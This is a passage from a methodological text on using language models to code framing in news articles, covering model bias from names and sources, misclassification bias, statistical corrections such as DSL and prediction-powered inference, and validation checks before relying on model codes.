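All four models shifted in the same direction, so a majority vote would not have helped. If the reductions in the last column apply to the emotional headlines, a shift of 0.16 to 0.35 points remains even with the full article. Some of the original shift may be sensible, because a reader who has only a headline can reasonably take alarmed wording as a sign that something serious happened, and the approximate number in the emotional version may suggest a different scale. The real headlines had smaller effects than the ones written for the test. Zhou and Zhang give no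 confidence intervals for these differences and warn that a fuller analysis might change them.

The first part of the study, an audit of 63,926 headlines, can be used to estimate how much such a shift would distort a comparison of outlets. The most heavily framed kinds of headline made up 17.2 percent of the total at the regional site Jingchu Net and 6.8 percent at the state news agency Xinhua. If the severity rating of each of these headlines rose by 0.7 points, the average would rise by 0.12 at Jingchu Net and 0.05 at Xinhua, creating a false gap of only 0.07 points between the outlets. A large effect on individual headlines can therefore have little effect on outlet averages, as long as most headlines are plain. The false gap would be much larger in a comparison of emotional headlines with objective ones.

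### People are swayed too

These effects may not be specific to models, since similar cues also influence human coders. Party labels influenced Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's coders, especially when the statement was ambiguous. When Zhou and Zhang had 20 people rate how misleading headlines about the real events were, a negative verb raised the ratings by 0.76 points, near the middle of the models' range of 0.33 to 1.06. The sample is too small to show that people and models are equally affected, and the result doesn't cover severity. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source cues biased people more than language models in judging whether arguments were fallacious. Human coders can also recognise a newspaper by its style and let their opinion of it influence how they code the article.

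This reply is right that sensitivity to names and sources is not in itself a reason to prefer human coders. Models were more easily swayed than people in the Austrian study but less easily swayed in the study of fallacies, so any claim about which coder is less biased needs to specify the task.

A team of people still has one advantage because its members differ and the researcher can decide who codes what. Suppose a strict coder records the safety frame in 30 percent of a set of articles and a lenient one records it in 40 percent. If the strict coder handles the broadsheet and the lenient one the tabloid, the study will find a ten-point gap even if both papers use the frame equally often. If each codes a random half of both papers, the recorded share will be about 35 percent for both. Balanced assignment turns differences between coders into random error. It doesn't remove a prejudice that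 all the coders share, such as a low opinion of the tabloid.

A single model codes every article, so there are no coders to balance. The researcher could divide the articles among several models, but models tend to share their errors. Human projects don't always divide texts among several coders in a way that balances their errors either. *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos* reports that nearly every manifesto in the Comparative Manifesto Project, a standard source on parties' positions, has had only one coder. The effects of a strict coder's habits can then be mistaken for a party's policy.

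### Hiding the name and the source

Telling the model to ignore the cue is the simplest remedy, but it works poorly. Vallejo Vera and Driggers instructed their models to disregard the party, but the party labels still affected the codes. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, found something similar with a different bias. Their models chose certain answers more often because of their order and labels, and telling the models that the order and labels were random did not reduce this bias.

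Blinding, or removing the cue before coding, is more dependable. A researcher can easily delete the outlet's name, web address and byline, and a frame seldom depends on them. But the article's style and content remain. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose one of three articles about the same event, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The models tended to pass over the right-leaning articles even without seeing the outlets' names, and showing the names increased the tendency. Blinding would have removed only the increase. The remaining tendency may reflect the quality of the articles, a reaction to their politics, or recognition of the outlet from its style.

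People's names are harder to remove. The invented names used by Elbouanani and colleagues keep the sentence readable, and Hoxha and Qirici note that such names give the context more weight in the coding. A neutral placeholder such as "Person A" avoids the associations of an invented name such as Vladimir but makes the text less like ordinary news. The software must use the same replacement for each person throughout an article, or the coder will lose track of who did what. It must also find every mention, including nicknames and insults, because missing these leaves the person recognisable in the most hostile articles.

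Masking can also remove what the codebook asks about. The table applies it in stages to an invented headline about the tent camp.

| Version | Headline | What the coder can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Mayor Reyes let camp spread for months, says police union" | |
| Name masked | "Mayor A let camp spread for months, says police union" | Which mayor it is |
| Office masked too | "Person A let camp spread for months, says police union" | Whether the headline blames the government |
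| Source masked too | "Person A let camp spread for months, says Group B" | Who is making the accusation |
| Wording neutralised too | "Person A did not close camp for months, says Group B" | That the headline blames anyone |

The second version is safe for nearly any frame. A coder can't apply Semetko and Valkenburg's responsibility frame to the third, because that frame depends on whether the story holds the government responsible. The fourth hides the newspaper's decision to quote the police rather than a charity, which is part of how it frames the story. The last removes the frame itself. Some names also have to stay because the writer uses them to pass judgement. If a columnist calls the mayor "our own Nixon", masking "Nixon" removes the moral evaluation.

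Coders may also need context to interpret an ambiguous sentence. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could mean helping them or getting rid of them. The party's name makes one reading more likely, so a coder who uses it may be right more often. But if the study tests whether the parties talk about immigration differently, a coder who relies on the name has partly assumed the answer. A sensible compromise is to code a sample twice, with and without the cue. The science news service idw published the same advice alongside Germani and Spitale's study. If the codes differ, a person can look at those texts and decide whether the cue helped to clarify the meaning or introduced prejudice. Matching codes are less reassuring if the model could have recognised the person or the paper without the cue.

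### When the frame moves the instrument

Swapping the names in a text should usually leave its code unchanged, but whether a change in wording should affect the code depends on the codebook. A model that codes threat framing should give different codes to "migrants arrive" and "migrants are invading", because the researcher wants to measure that difference, while a model that codes how many people came should give both the same code. If the codebook's indicators are vague, researchers can't tell whether a different code is an error.

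The danger is greatest when one model codes both the frame and a variable that the study relates to it. Suppose a researcher asks whether newspapers save emotional headlines for severe events, and has a model code both emotion and severity from the same headlines. If every event were equally severe, at 3 on a five-point scale, a shift like the one Zhou and Zhang measured would give the plain headlines an average severity of 3.0 and the emotional ones about 3.7. The researcher would conclude that editors match their tone to the facts, when the tone itself produced the difference in coded severity. Masking can't fix this, because the emotional words that shift the severity codes are also what the researcher is studying. The researcher needs to take severity from a source that doesn't depend on the newspaper's wording, such as casualty figures or the fire service's records.

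No outside record exists for the frame itself. A model that takes alarmed language as a sign of the public safety frame will produce most of its false positives in newspapers that dramatise everything. Paired texts can test for this, as they can for a reliance on topic. The researcher rewrites some articles to remove the alarmed language but keep the danger to outsiders, and others to remove the danger but keep the alarmed language. The model should still assign the public safety code after the first change, but not after the second.

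## How do coding errors distort findings, and can human labels correct them?

Suppose outlets A and B each use the public safety frame in 20 percent of their articles. A model finds 90 percent of the articles that carry the frame at both outlets. Among the articles that lack it, the model wrongly records the frame in 5 percent at A and in 15 percent at B, perhaps because B's vocabulary is more lurid. The recorded shares are

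A: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 22 percent,

B: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 30 percent.

A researcher who trusts the model will report a gap of eight percentage points that doesn't exist, even though the model codes 94 percent of A's articles and 86 percent of B's correctly. Its overall accuracy is 90 percent if the outlets publish equally many articles, and its F1 is 0.78.

Coding more articles doesn't remove this bias. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from 6.3 to 9.7 points with 5,000 articles from each outlet, and from 7.5 to 8.5 with 50,000. These intervals account only for sampling error, not coding error, so a larger sample narrows them around the wrong value.

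If the error rates were the same at both outlets, the model would not create a false gap, but it would shrink a real one. An outlet's recorded share is

f + (t − f) × p,

where p is the true share, t is the proportion of framed articles the model finds and f is its false-alarm rate. A real gap is therefore multiplied by t − f. If t is 0.90 and f is 0.10 at both outlets, a real gap of ten points will appear as eight. So the same reported gap can come from a real gap of ten points or from none at all, and the model's accuracy is 90 percent in both cases.

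### Misclassification bias in regressions

Statisticians call this distortion misclassification bias. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, demonstrate it with Perspective, a widely used classifier that detects toxic comments. They took 448,000 comments from news sites that people had already labelled for toxicity and for whether the comment disclosed someone's race or ethnicity. Measured against those labels, Perspective had an accuracy of 92 percent and an F1 of 0.79. But it wrongly marked comments as toxic more often when they disclosed race or ethnicity. The correlation between error and disclosure was only 0.12, which was enough to change the answers to two research questions:

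- Do toxic comments get fewer likes? With Perspective's codes, a regression found a small negative relationship. With the human labels, it found none.
- Are likes related to disclosure once toxicity is taken into account? Here Perspective's codes hid a relationship that the human labels revealed.

Coding errors can exaggerate an effect as well as shrink it, although many researchers assume they only pull estimates towards zero and so make a study too cautious. Random errors do shrink the estimate in a simple linear regression with one predictor. Suppose articles with the safety frame get 50 reader comments on average and other articles get 30. At outlet B, only 60 percent of the articles the model marks as framed really are, so those articles average 42 comments, while the rest average about 31. The difference shrinks from 20 comments to 11. With a second predictor, the bias is harder to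 predict. If the regression also includes the outlet, and one outlet uses the frame more, the outlet's coefficient will include part of the frame's effect because the frame is badly measured. Errors that depend on the text can push an estimate in any direction.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained classifiers on text. Of these, 85 percent reported a measure such as precision or recall, 19 percent acknowledged that the classifier's mistakes could affect the findings, and one study corrected for them.

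### Correcting the two outlets

A researcher can estimate the error for each outlet by having people code a random sample of its articles. If the coders label 200 articles per outlet without mistakes, the average result will be as follows.

| Who records the frame | Outlet A | Outlet B |
|---|---|---|
| Human coder and model | 36 | 36 |
| Human coder only | 4 | 4 |
| Model only | 8 | 24 |
| Neither | 152 | 136 |

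The correction subtracts the model's false alarms in the sample from its misses, divides the result by the sample size, and adds that to the model's share for the whole collection. For A, this gives 22 percent + (4 − 8) ÷ 200, or 20 percent. For B, it gives 30 percent + (4 − 24) ÷ 200, also 20 percent, so the false gap disappears.

The counts will vary from sample to sample. If the collection is very large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the differences between human and model codes in the sample. The variance of these differences is 0.060 at A and 0.130 at B, so the standard error of the gap is √((0.060 + 0.130) ÷ 200), or 3.1 percentage points. If the researcher ignored the model and used only the 400 human codes, the standard error would be √((0.16 + 0.16) ÷ 200), or 4.0 points. Without the model, people would have to code about 340 articles per outlet to reach 3.1 points, about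 140 more than with it.

The researcher must estimate the errors separately for each outlet. The model's false-alarm rate, pooled across both outlets, is 10 percent. Solving the earlier formula for p with this rate gives 15 percent for A ((0.22 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80) and 25 percent for B. This correction widens the false gap from eight points to ten. Any correction that relies on a single published recall and false-alarm rate can widen a false gap in the same way.

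### A maximum-likelihood correction

Real studies often have several predictors, and a researcher can't take a separate sample for every combination of outlet, topic and year. TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose to estimate the finding and the model's errors together. For an article from outlet x that nobody has read, the probability that the model gives it code c is

P(c | x) = Σ P(y | x) × P(c | y, x),

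where the sum runs over the possible true codes y. The term P(y | x) describes how common the frame is at the outlet, which is what the researcher wants to know. The term P(c | y, x) is the error model. For an unread article from B that the model has marked as framed, the sum is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15, or 0.30. When a person has coded the article, y is known and only one term of the sum remains. The software looks for the shares and error rates that make all the observed codes, human and automated, most probable.

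If the frame is a predictor, as in the example about reader comments, the method also needs a model of how common the frame is, and the method can let the errors depend on the outcome. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared this method with three other corrections in simulations, using classifiers that were right only 72 to 74 percent of the time and 100 to 400 human codes. A method is consistent if its estimate approaches the true value as the amount of data grows.

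| What the classifier codes | Errors | Without correction | Consistent corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predictor | Random | Pulled towards zero | Maximum likelihood, multiple imputation, regression calibration |
| A predictor | Related to the outcome | Wrong sign | Maximum likelihood, multiple imputation |
| The outcome | Random | Biased | Maximum likelihood |
| The outcome | Related to a predictor | Strongly biased | Maximum likelihood |

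Multiple imputation fills in the missing human codes several times with plausible values and pools the results. Regression calibration replaces the classifier's codes with predictions learned from the human-coded sample. Estimates from the human codes alone were also consistent in every simulation, though less precise. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to analyse the human codes first and to automate only if they can't answer the question with those codes.

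The maximum-likelihood method depends on a correct error model. If errors differ by outlet and a researcher omits outlet from the error model, the method uses the same pooled error rates that widened the gap. The previous section listed many features that can affect a language model's codes, including names, sources and headline wording, and a researcher can't be sure the error model includes them all.

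### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, avoid the error model by relying on how the researcher chose the articles for human coding. Their method, design-based supervised learning or DSL, gives every article a new value,

ỹ = g + (R ÷ π) × (y − g).

Here g is a prediction of the human code, based on the model's code and anything else known about the article. R is 1 if a person coded the article and 0 if not, y is the human code, and π is the probability that the researcher selects the article for human coding. The researcher then uses ỹ in place of the frame code in the regression.

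Suppose B has 5,000 articles and people code a random 200, so π is 0.04 and each human-coded article represents 25. Suppose also that g is the model's code. An unread article that the model marks as framed keeps the value 1. In the human-coded sample, a false alarm gets 1 + 25 × (0 − 1), or −24, and a miss gets 0 + 25 × (1 − 0), or 25. These values make no sense as codes for single articles, but with 4 misses and 24 false alarms in the sample, the average over all 5,000 articles is 0.30 + 25 × (4 − 24) ÷ 5,000, or 20 percent.

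The method works however bad g is. Over repeated random selections, R averages π, so R ÷ π averages 1 and ỹ averages g + (y − g), which is y. A poor g only makes the result less precise. This argument assumes nothing about the model's errors, but it requires the true selection probabilities, which need not be equal. Suppose the researcher, hoping to catch more mistakes, has people code 100 of the 1,500 articles at B that the model marked as framed and 100 of the 3,500 others. The coders will find about 40 false alarms and three misses. With weights of 15 and 35, the corrected share is again 20 percent. If the researcher forgets the weights and treats the 200 articles as a simple random sample, the corrected share would be about 11 percent.

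Every article must have a known, nonzero probability of being selected for human coding. If people check only the articles the model marked as framed, no weighting can recover the framed articles it missed. Samples of the articles that were easiest to obtain also fail, because their selection probabilities are unknown.

Ordinary confidence intervals also assume that the researcher fixed the sample size in advance. A researcher who recalculates the gap after every batch of human codes, and stops once the interval excludes zero, will too often find a gap that doesn't exist. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a correction for human checks that arrive in sequence, so researchers can monitor the results and stop once they are precise enough.

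Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 18 datasets. In one, on misinformation, the language model was 78 percent accurate. Its uncorrected estimate of how common misinformation was had a bias of 9 percentage points, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value less than 1 percent of the time. With 100 human labels, DSL removed the bias, and its intervals contained the true value 96 percent of the time. Its root-mean-square error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On toxic language, where the model was only 57 percent accurate, DSL's error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone, so adding the weaker model barely reduced the error.

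### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in the same year, also adds a correction from a human-coded sample to a model's predictions. In its basic form it uses the model's output directly as g, as in the example above, whereas DSL learns g from the human codes. At B, 60 percent of the articles the model marks as framed are framed, so the best g for such an article is 0.60, while at A it is 0.82. With the best values of g, the standard error of the gap would fall from 3.1 to 2.7 points, but the researcher has to estimate them from the same 400 human codes and won't gain quite as much. DSL splits the human-coded articles into groups and predicts each group from the others, so that an article's own human code doesn't influence its prediction.

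Learning g matters most for rare frames. Suppose a frame appears in 5 percent of articles, and a model misses it in 1 percent of all articles and wrongly records it in another 5 percent. The model is 94 percent accurate, but the differences between human and model codes have a variance of 0.058, while the human codes alone have a variance of 0.048. Adding the model's codes directly would therefore make the estimate less precise than leaving them out. A learned g can avoid this by giving the model's positive codes a low value.

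### How often do model codes change a conclusion?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often researchers would reach a wrong conclusion by using a language model's codes uncorrected. They took 37 coding tasks from 21 published datasets and had 18 models code the texts with several prompts per task, producing 13 million codes. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether two groups of texts differed in how often they belonged to a category, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human and with model codes and compared the statistical significance and direction of the differences found.

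| Source of codes | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The false-positive rate covers the hypotheses for which the human codes showed no significant difference, and the next two columns cover the hypotheses for which they showed one. The overall risk is half the sum of the three rates, which gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight, and it was about 31 percent for the best models. GPT-4o missed far fewer differences than the small Llama model but produced false positives just as often. Random labels rarely produce false positives, because random errors fall equally on both groups of texts.

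The risk ranged from 5 percent for detecting humour to more than 65 percent for some models on the hardest tasks, which included classifying the frames of tweets. Even some models with an F1 above 0.93 had a risk above 50 percent. When a model found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was still off by an average of 41 percent for GPT-4o and by more for the other models.

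Different models also led to different conclusions. For 94 percent of the hypotheses without a significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. This is a strong reason to fix the model and prompt in advance. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) finds that frontier models still disagree widely, and argues that choosing a model therefore means choosing a pattern of errors.

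### False positives traded for missed effects

Baumann and colleagues then tried 21 ways of using human codes to reduce the risk. Replacing some of the model's codes with human ones, without statistical correction, left false positives at 30 to 38 percent. DSL and a related method, confidence-driven inference, both reduced them substantially. Confidence-driven inference has people code the texts the model is likely to get wrong and adjusts how much it relies on the model's codes. With 100 human codes, it brought false positives down to the intended 5 percent. But the corrections raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

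Suppose outlet B really uses the frame in 25 percent of its articles and outlet A in 20 percent. With the model's codes for 5,000 articles from each, the gap will almost certainly be significant. With the correction, the standard error is 3.1 points, and a real gap of five points will be significant only about 37 percent of the time. Much of the significance lost to the correction was never evidence of a real gap, because the uncorrected analysis would have found a gap in that direction even if there were none. If A were the outlet at 25 percent and B the one at 20, the model would record 26 percent for A and 30 percent for B, and the researcher would confidently report that B uses the frame more. A researcher who wants to detect a gap of five points reliably needs more human codes.

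More surprisingly, the human codes alone usually did better than a correction that combined human and model codes. With 1,000 human codes and no model, the overall risk fell to about 20 percent. In theory, a well-chosen correction should be at least as precise as the human codes it uses, apart from the precision lost in estimating g.

### Replies and newer models

The computer scientist Dallas Card, in the blog post *Language Model Hacking*, accepts that results vary widely with the choice of model and prompt, but doubts several parts of Baumann and colleagues' measurement. They removed the texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining human codes as free of error, so any better answer from a model counts as a mistake. Their division into real and absent differences is also fragile, because a hypothesis with a p-value of 0.04 from human codes and 0.06 from a model's codes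 counts as a missed effect, though the two results are nearly the same.

Card also considers some of the hypotheses artificial. About half came from splits such as whether a text contained a certain word, rather than from information supplied with the datasets. That word might affect the model's code, which would produce a false difference. This is a fair objection to using 31 percent as an estimate for social science in general. It is weaker for research on news frames, because researchers there usually want to compare outlets, and outlets do differ in the words they use.

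Card is puzzled by DSL's poor performance and wonders whether a few cases distort the average. Other studies disagree about how many human labels the method needs. A parallel study by Eddie Yang and colleagues, which Card also discusses, found that most studies would need 800 to 1,000 before DSL helped. *Debiasing LLM Annotations in Low-Sample Regimes* found that corrections reduced estimation error with as few as 20. The gains were most consistent for simple shares and linear regressions. Logistic regression, which Baumann and colleagues used throughout, stayed biased after correction because with so few labels the software had to hold the coefficients close to zero.

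The most recent test, Wang and Li's *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), used three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B, to code news sentences as factual or opinionated, online comments for hate speech, and protest reports by type of event. Each model gave a probability for every category instead of a single code, so a sentence rated 55 percent likely to be opinion counts differently from one rated 95 percent. Human coders labelled 100 news sentences, with five judgements each, 300 comments and 450 protest reports. The table shows the typical error of the regression coefficients, in percentage points.

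| Texts | Human codes only | Claude Sonnet 5 with DSL | Qwen3-32B with DSL | Qwen3-32B, uncorrected codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 12.4 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 12.3 |
| Hate speech | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Protest reports | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

DSL with probabilities did better than the human codes alone for all three models on all three datasets. On the news sentences, the gain with Claude Sonnet 5 was equivalent to adding roughly 40 percent more human coding. The simpler correction, which uses the model's single code as g, was slightly or clearly worse than the human codes alone for every model on hate speech and protests. Many of the protest categories are probably uncommon, so the problem with rare frames described above may explain this.

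Estimates from Qwen's uncorrected codes were closest to the truth on two of the three datasets. An estimate with a small bias can be more accurate than an unbiased one based on a few hundred human codes. But coding more texts with the model doesn't remove the bias, and on the news sentences the bias was large enough to cancel the advantage. A researcher can't tell whether the bias is small enough without human codes. Human codes also make it easy to calculate the standard error with and without the model, and to drop the model if it doesn't lower the error.

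### When the human codes are wrong

All of these corrections treat the human codes as correct, which TeBlunthuis and colleagues list among the limits of their method. The harm from human mistakes depends on whether they favour one group of texts. Mistakes that are equally common at both outlets make both corrected shares wrong but create no false gap between them.

Suppose that outlet B's lurid style also misleads the human coders. They wrongly record the frame in 10 percent of the B articles that lack it, and make no other mistakes. The corrected share will approach 20 percent for A and 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80, or 28 percent, for B. The gap is eight points, the same as in the uncorrected model output. A researcher would probably take this as confirmation, and further human coding would only narrow the interval around the false gap.

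Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023), in *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning*, simulated what such mistakes do to classifiers trained on human codes. Five artificial coders worked on texts of which 20 percent belonged to the category, and made one of three kinds of error:

- random errors, as when a tired coder overlooks something;
- individual systematic errors, as when one coder is stricter than the rest or favours a political party;
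- joint systematic errors, as when the codebook is unclear or all the coders share an assumption.

Reliability tests can't reveal errors that coders share, and a classifier that learns these errors can still have a high F1 if the test labels come from the same coders. Oschatz and colleagues therefore compared each classifier's observed F1, scored against the human codes, with its true F1, scored against the simulated truth. They conclude that an alpha of at least 0.8 is desirable for training data and that researchers must avoid systematic errors "at all costs".

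They also compared ways of assembling the training data. The best samples came from having one person code each text or taking the majority code of several people, rather than keeping only the texts on which everyone agreed. Requiring full agreement leaves a smaller sample of easier texts. Baumann and colleagues required it, so their risk figures may be too low for ordinary news collections, which include ambiguous articles.

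*In Validations We Trust?* (Hyunjin Song and colleagues, 2020) studied how imperfect human labels affect the validation of automated coding. Oschatz and colleagues cite it for the view that agreement among the coders, established before the main coding starts, matters most for valid results. Agreement is necessary, but the example of outlet B shows that it isn't enough.

### Correcting the correctors

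Researchers often have experts review some of the human codes. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, published in July, turn this into a second correction inside the first. The model codes every article, ordinary coders code a random sample, and an expert or panel settles the codes for a random part of that sample. The value for each article becomes

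ỹ = g + (R ÷ π) × (m − g) + (RV ÷ πρ) × (a − m).

As before, g is the prediction for all articles, and R and π describe the selection for human coding. The new term m predicts the expert's code from everything known about a human-coded article, including what the ordinary coders recorded. V is 1 if an expert reviewed the article, ρ is the known probability of that review, and a is the expert's code. The middle part of the formula uses the ordinary coders' work to correct the model, and the last part uses the expert's codes to correct the ordinary coders.

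At outlet B, the misled coders record the frame in 56 of 200 articles (28 percent) instead of the correct 40 (20 percent). An expert who reviews a random 50 of the 200 will find four false alarms on average. Subtracting 4 ÷ 50, or eight points, brings B back to 20 percent. But with so few reviews, this correction alone has a standard error of about 3.8 points for B, larger than the standard error of the whole gap when the human codes were perfect.

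Experts usually review only the articles on which the ordinary coders disagree. Chew and Williams allow a higher probability of review for these articles but also require the expert to review some on which the coders agree. Otherwise, the expert can't discover cases where the same style misled both coders into the same error.

Chew and Williams tested the method on artificial data and on Wikipedia discussion comments labeled by crowd workers. The method's 95 percent intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. When the ordinary coders' labels were informative, the typical error was 10 to 17 percent smaller than with the experts' codes alone.

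### What no correction can repair

The second correction uses the expert's codes instead of the coders' as the standard of truth. Chew and Williams define the truth as the code an article would get under the review procedure, and state that this matches the intended construct only if the procedure is valid. If the codebook for the public safety frame actually picks out articles about fires, the expert will apply it faithfully, and the corrected shares will accurately estimate how often each outlet writes about fires. The statistics can't reveal this error, because they would look the same if the codebook were good.

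A correction also cannot account for articles that were never in the collection. If B has deleted its most alarmist stories from its website, or the researcher applies this year's error rates to next year's coverage, the human-coded sample cannot show how the articles outside the collection differ from those in it. DSL assumes that the whole collection is available when the sampling begins.

Correcting the totals also leaves errors in the individual codes. At outlet B, 40 percent of the articles the model marked as framed still lack the frame, and we know which ones only where people have read the articles. A researcher can report B's corrected share of 20 percent, but shouldn't use an article as an example of the frame, or tell a journalist that their article was alarmist, without reading it first.

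Finally, the formulas require a 0 or a 1 for every human-coded article, even one on which coders could validly disagree. If either code would be reasonable for 5 percent of B's articles, two expert panels with different coding habits could produce corrected shares up to five points apart. Neither panel would be wrong, and neither panel's confidence interval would account for that difference.

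## Which checks should come before a model's codes are used?

Every correction in the previous section needs human codes, a fixed model and a sample drawn by a known rule, so a researcher has to arrange all three before the coding starts. Several teams have published procedures for this and agree on many points, but only some of their advice is based on tests.

### Four published procedures

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) takes a researcher through a project in Python or R. The researcher sets a target for agreement in advance, keeps the test articles out of the prompt, and logs every prompt, model version and setting. Camuffo and colleagues concentrate on unstable codes. For a single yes-or-no code, they call for at least three paraphrases of the prompt with ten runs each, which makes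 at least 30 codes per article. They prefer to use two models from different families and run each paraphrase twenty times on each model, which makes at least 120.

Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, trace errors to the codebook, the human reference labels, the prompt and the model. Their workflow, SILICON, deals with each in turn. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt before the analysis and reporting every combination tried. Of the 93 papers they reviewed on coding with language models, 85 recommended the practice, but 48 of those ignored validation.

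| Procedure | Human codes | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Separate sets for development, selection and testing | One worked example, about students' study goals |
| Camuffo and colleagues | A small set for calibration | Demonstrations on a handful of business texts |
| Cheng and colleagues | Typically 100 to 200 texts, preferably coded by experts | Nine tasks from management research, and simulations |
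| Baumann and colleagues | Human codes alone where false positives matter most | 37 coding tasks and 2,361 hypotheses |

All four teams treat the model as a measuring instrument that a researcher must test on each task, but they disagree about how much the prompt matters. Fang and colleagues say prompt design is often the most consequential decision. Baumann and colleagues found that it accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, compared with 21 percent for the task. The SILICON results suggest a way to reconcile these views. Refining the coding guidelines over several rounds raised kappa between model and people by 0.1 to 0.5, while moving the instructions within the prompt made no significant difference. Researchers should therefore spend their time defining the frame rather than adjusting the prompt's phrasing.

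The teams also differ on using several models. Camuffo and colleagues had six models compare the same two business plans 20 times each. One model chose plan A every time, and another chose plan B 85 percent of the time, so the researchers want at least two model families used where the stakes allow it. Cheng and colleagues found that combining models helped on some tasks but made no difference in at least one case. Because models share many errors, a second model is more useful for flagging doubtful articles than for confirming codes.

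### From human coders to a fixed prompt

The first check in a framing study is whether human coders agree with each other. At least two coders, or three if the researcher wants to run the tests described below, apply the codebook independently until they agree well enough on articles that nobody has discussed. If trained people can't apply the definition of the public safety frame consistently, the model's score means little, whether it is high or low. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement was 0.1 to 0.4 higher among experts than among crowd workers. They also warn that researchers who code their own material may favour their hypotheses without noticing, so independent assistants are safer.

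The later steps are still necessary when human coders agree well. Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how well people agreed on a task and how often a model's codes led to wrong conclusions. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using a model at all where experts disagree for substantive reasons, as they probably do about some frames.

The researcher then chooses the model and prompt on development data, which are articles set aside for trial and error. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10 to 20 percent of the human-coded articles to try out prompts, 40 to 60 percent to choose among the finished prompts, and 20 to 30 percent for the final test. The final test needs its own articles because the best score among several prompts is usually partly due to luck. Suppose ten prompts would each code 85 percent of articles correctly in the long run. On 100 articles, their scores have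 a standard error of 3.6 points, and if the scores vary independently, the best will average about 90 percent. Real prompts tend to fail on the same articles, which usually makes the exaggeration smaller, but removing it still requires fresh articles.

After choosing, the researcher fixes the exact model version, prompt, settings and rule for turning the output into a code. A dated public record of these choices is worth making. With the models and prompts that Baumann and colleagues tried, a dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68 percent of the real differences by picking a suitable combination, and readers would have had almost no way to notice.

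### A fresh sample, coded blind

People then code a random sample of articles not used in development, without seeing the model's codes. To save time, Fang and colleagues also allow a strong model to draft the reference labels and people to verify them. This is risky for frames because a coder who sees a plausible code may accept it. Annotators in the migration study, for example, generally found a model's reasoning sensible even though its codes often differed from the reference labels.

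Fang and colleagues also recommend a test set with roughly equal numbers from each category. This gives a better estimate of recall for a rare frame, but it overstates precision. If a model finds 80 percent of the framed articles and wrongly records the frame in 5 percent of the others, its precision is 0.94 on a test set where half the articles carry the frame, but 0.64 in a collection where one in ten does. As with alpha, the researcher has to weight a balanced sample back to the true shares.

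The researcher should report misses and false alarms separately for every frame, outlet and person that the study compares. Error rates that "did not differ significantly" between outlets may still differ substantially. With 40 framed articles from each of two outlets and recall near 80 percent, the difference in recall would have to reach nearly 18 points to be significant. The researcher should therefore give the difference with its interval, so that readers can see how large it might be.

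### Changed names, new versions, new stories

The researcher can use the same articles for the experiments with names, sources and wording described earlier. Before changing the articles, the researcher should run the model on them again, because some codes may differ between identical runs. In one test by Camuffo and colleagues, the probability GPT-4o assigned to one answer ranged from 0.68 to 0.92 over 100 identical requests.

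The direction of the changes matters as well as their number, because changes split evenly between directions add noise but little bias. Suppose replacing the mayor's name changes 12 of 200 codes, ten of them from "absent" to "present". If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4 percent of the time. The researcher should then mask the name or stop comparing that mayor with others.

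Companies update and retire their models, sometimes in the middle of a study. Cheng and colleagues point out that a researcher can train new people on an old codebook but can't recover a retired model. Camuffo and colleagues keep an audit set, a fixed collection of texts that they code again whenever the version changes. Two versions can be equally accurate and still record a frame at different rates. If the old version missed the frame in ten of 200 articles and the new one wrongly records it in ten of the same 200, both are 95 percent accurate. But the share of articles recorded as having the frame jumps by ten percentage points, and a study of trends would show that jump on the day of the update.

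An audit set can't reveal a change in the news, because its articles stay the same. If the tent camp closes and reporters turn to a court case about the fires, "danger" and "needles" may appear in articles about evidence rather than neighbours. People then have to code a new random sample of the recent coverage.

Open-weight models avoid unannounced updates because anyone can download and keep them. For every task on which a closed model did best, Cheng and colleagues found at least one open-weight model whose performance was not detectably different. But with 100 to 200 texts, a test can easily miss a difference. If exactly one of two models is right on 15 percent of 150 texts, the 95 percent interval for the difference in accuracy extends about six points either way. Researchers should instead use a non-inferiority test to check that a backup model is not much worse than the closed one.

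### When is a model good enough?

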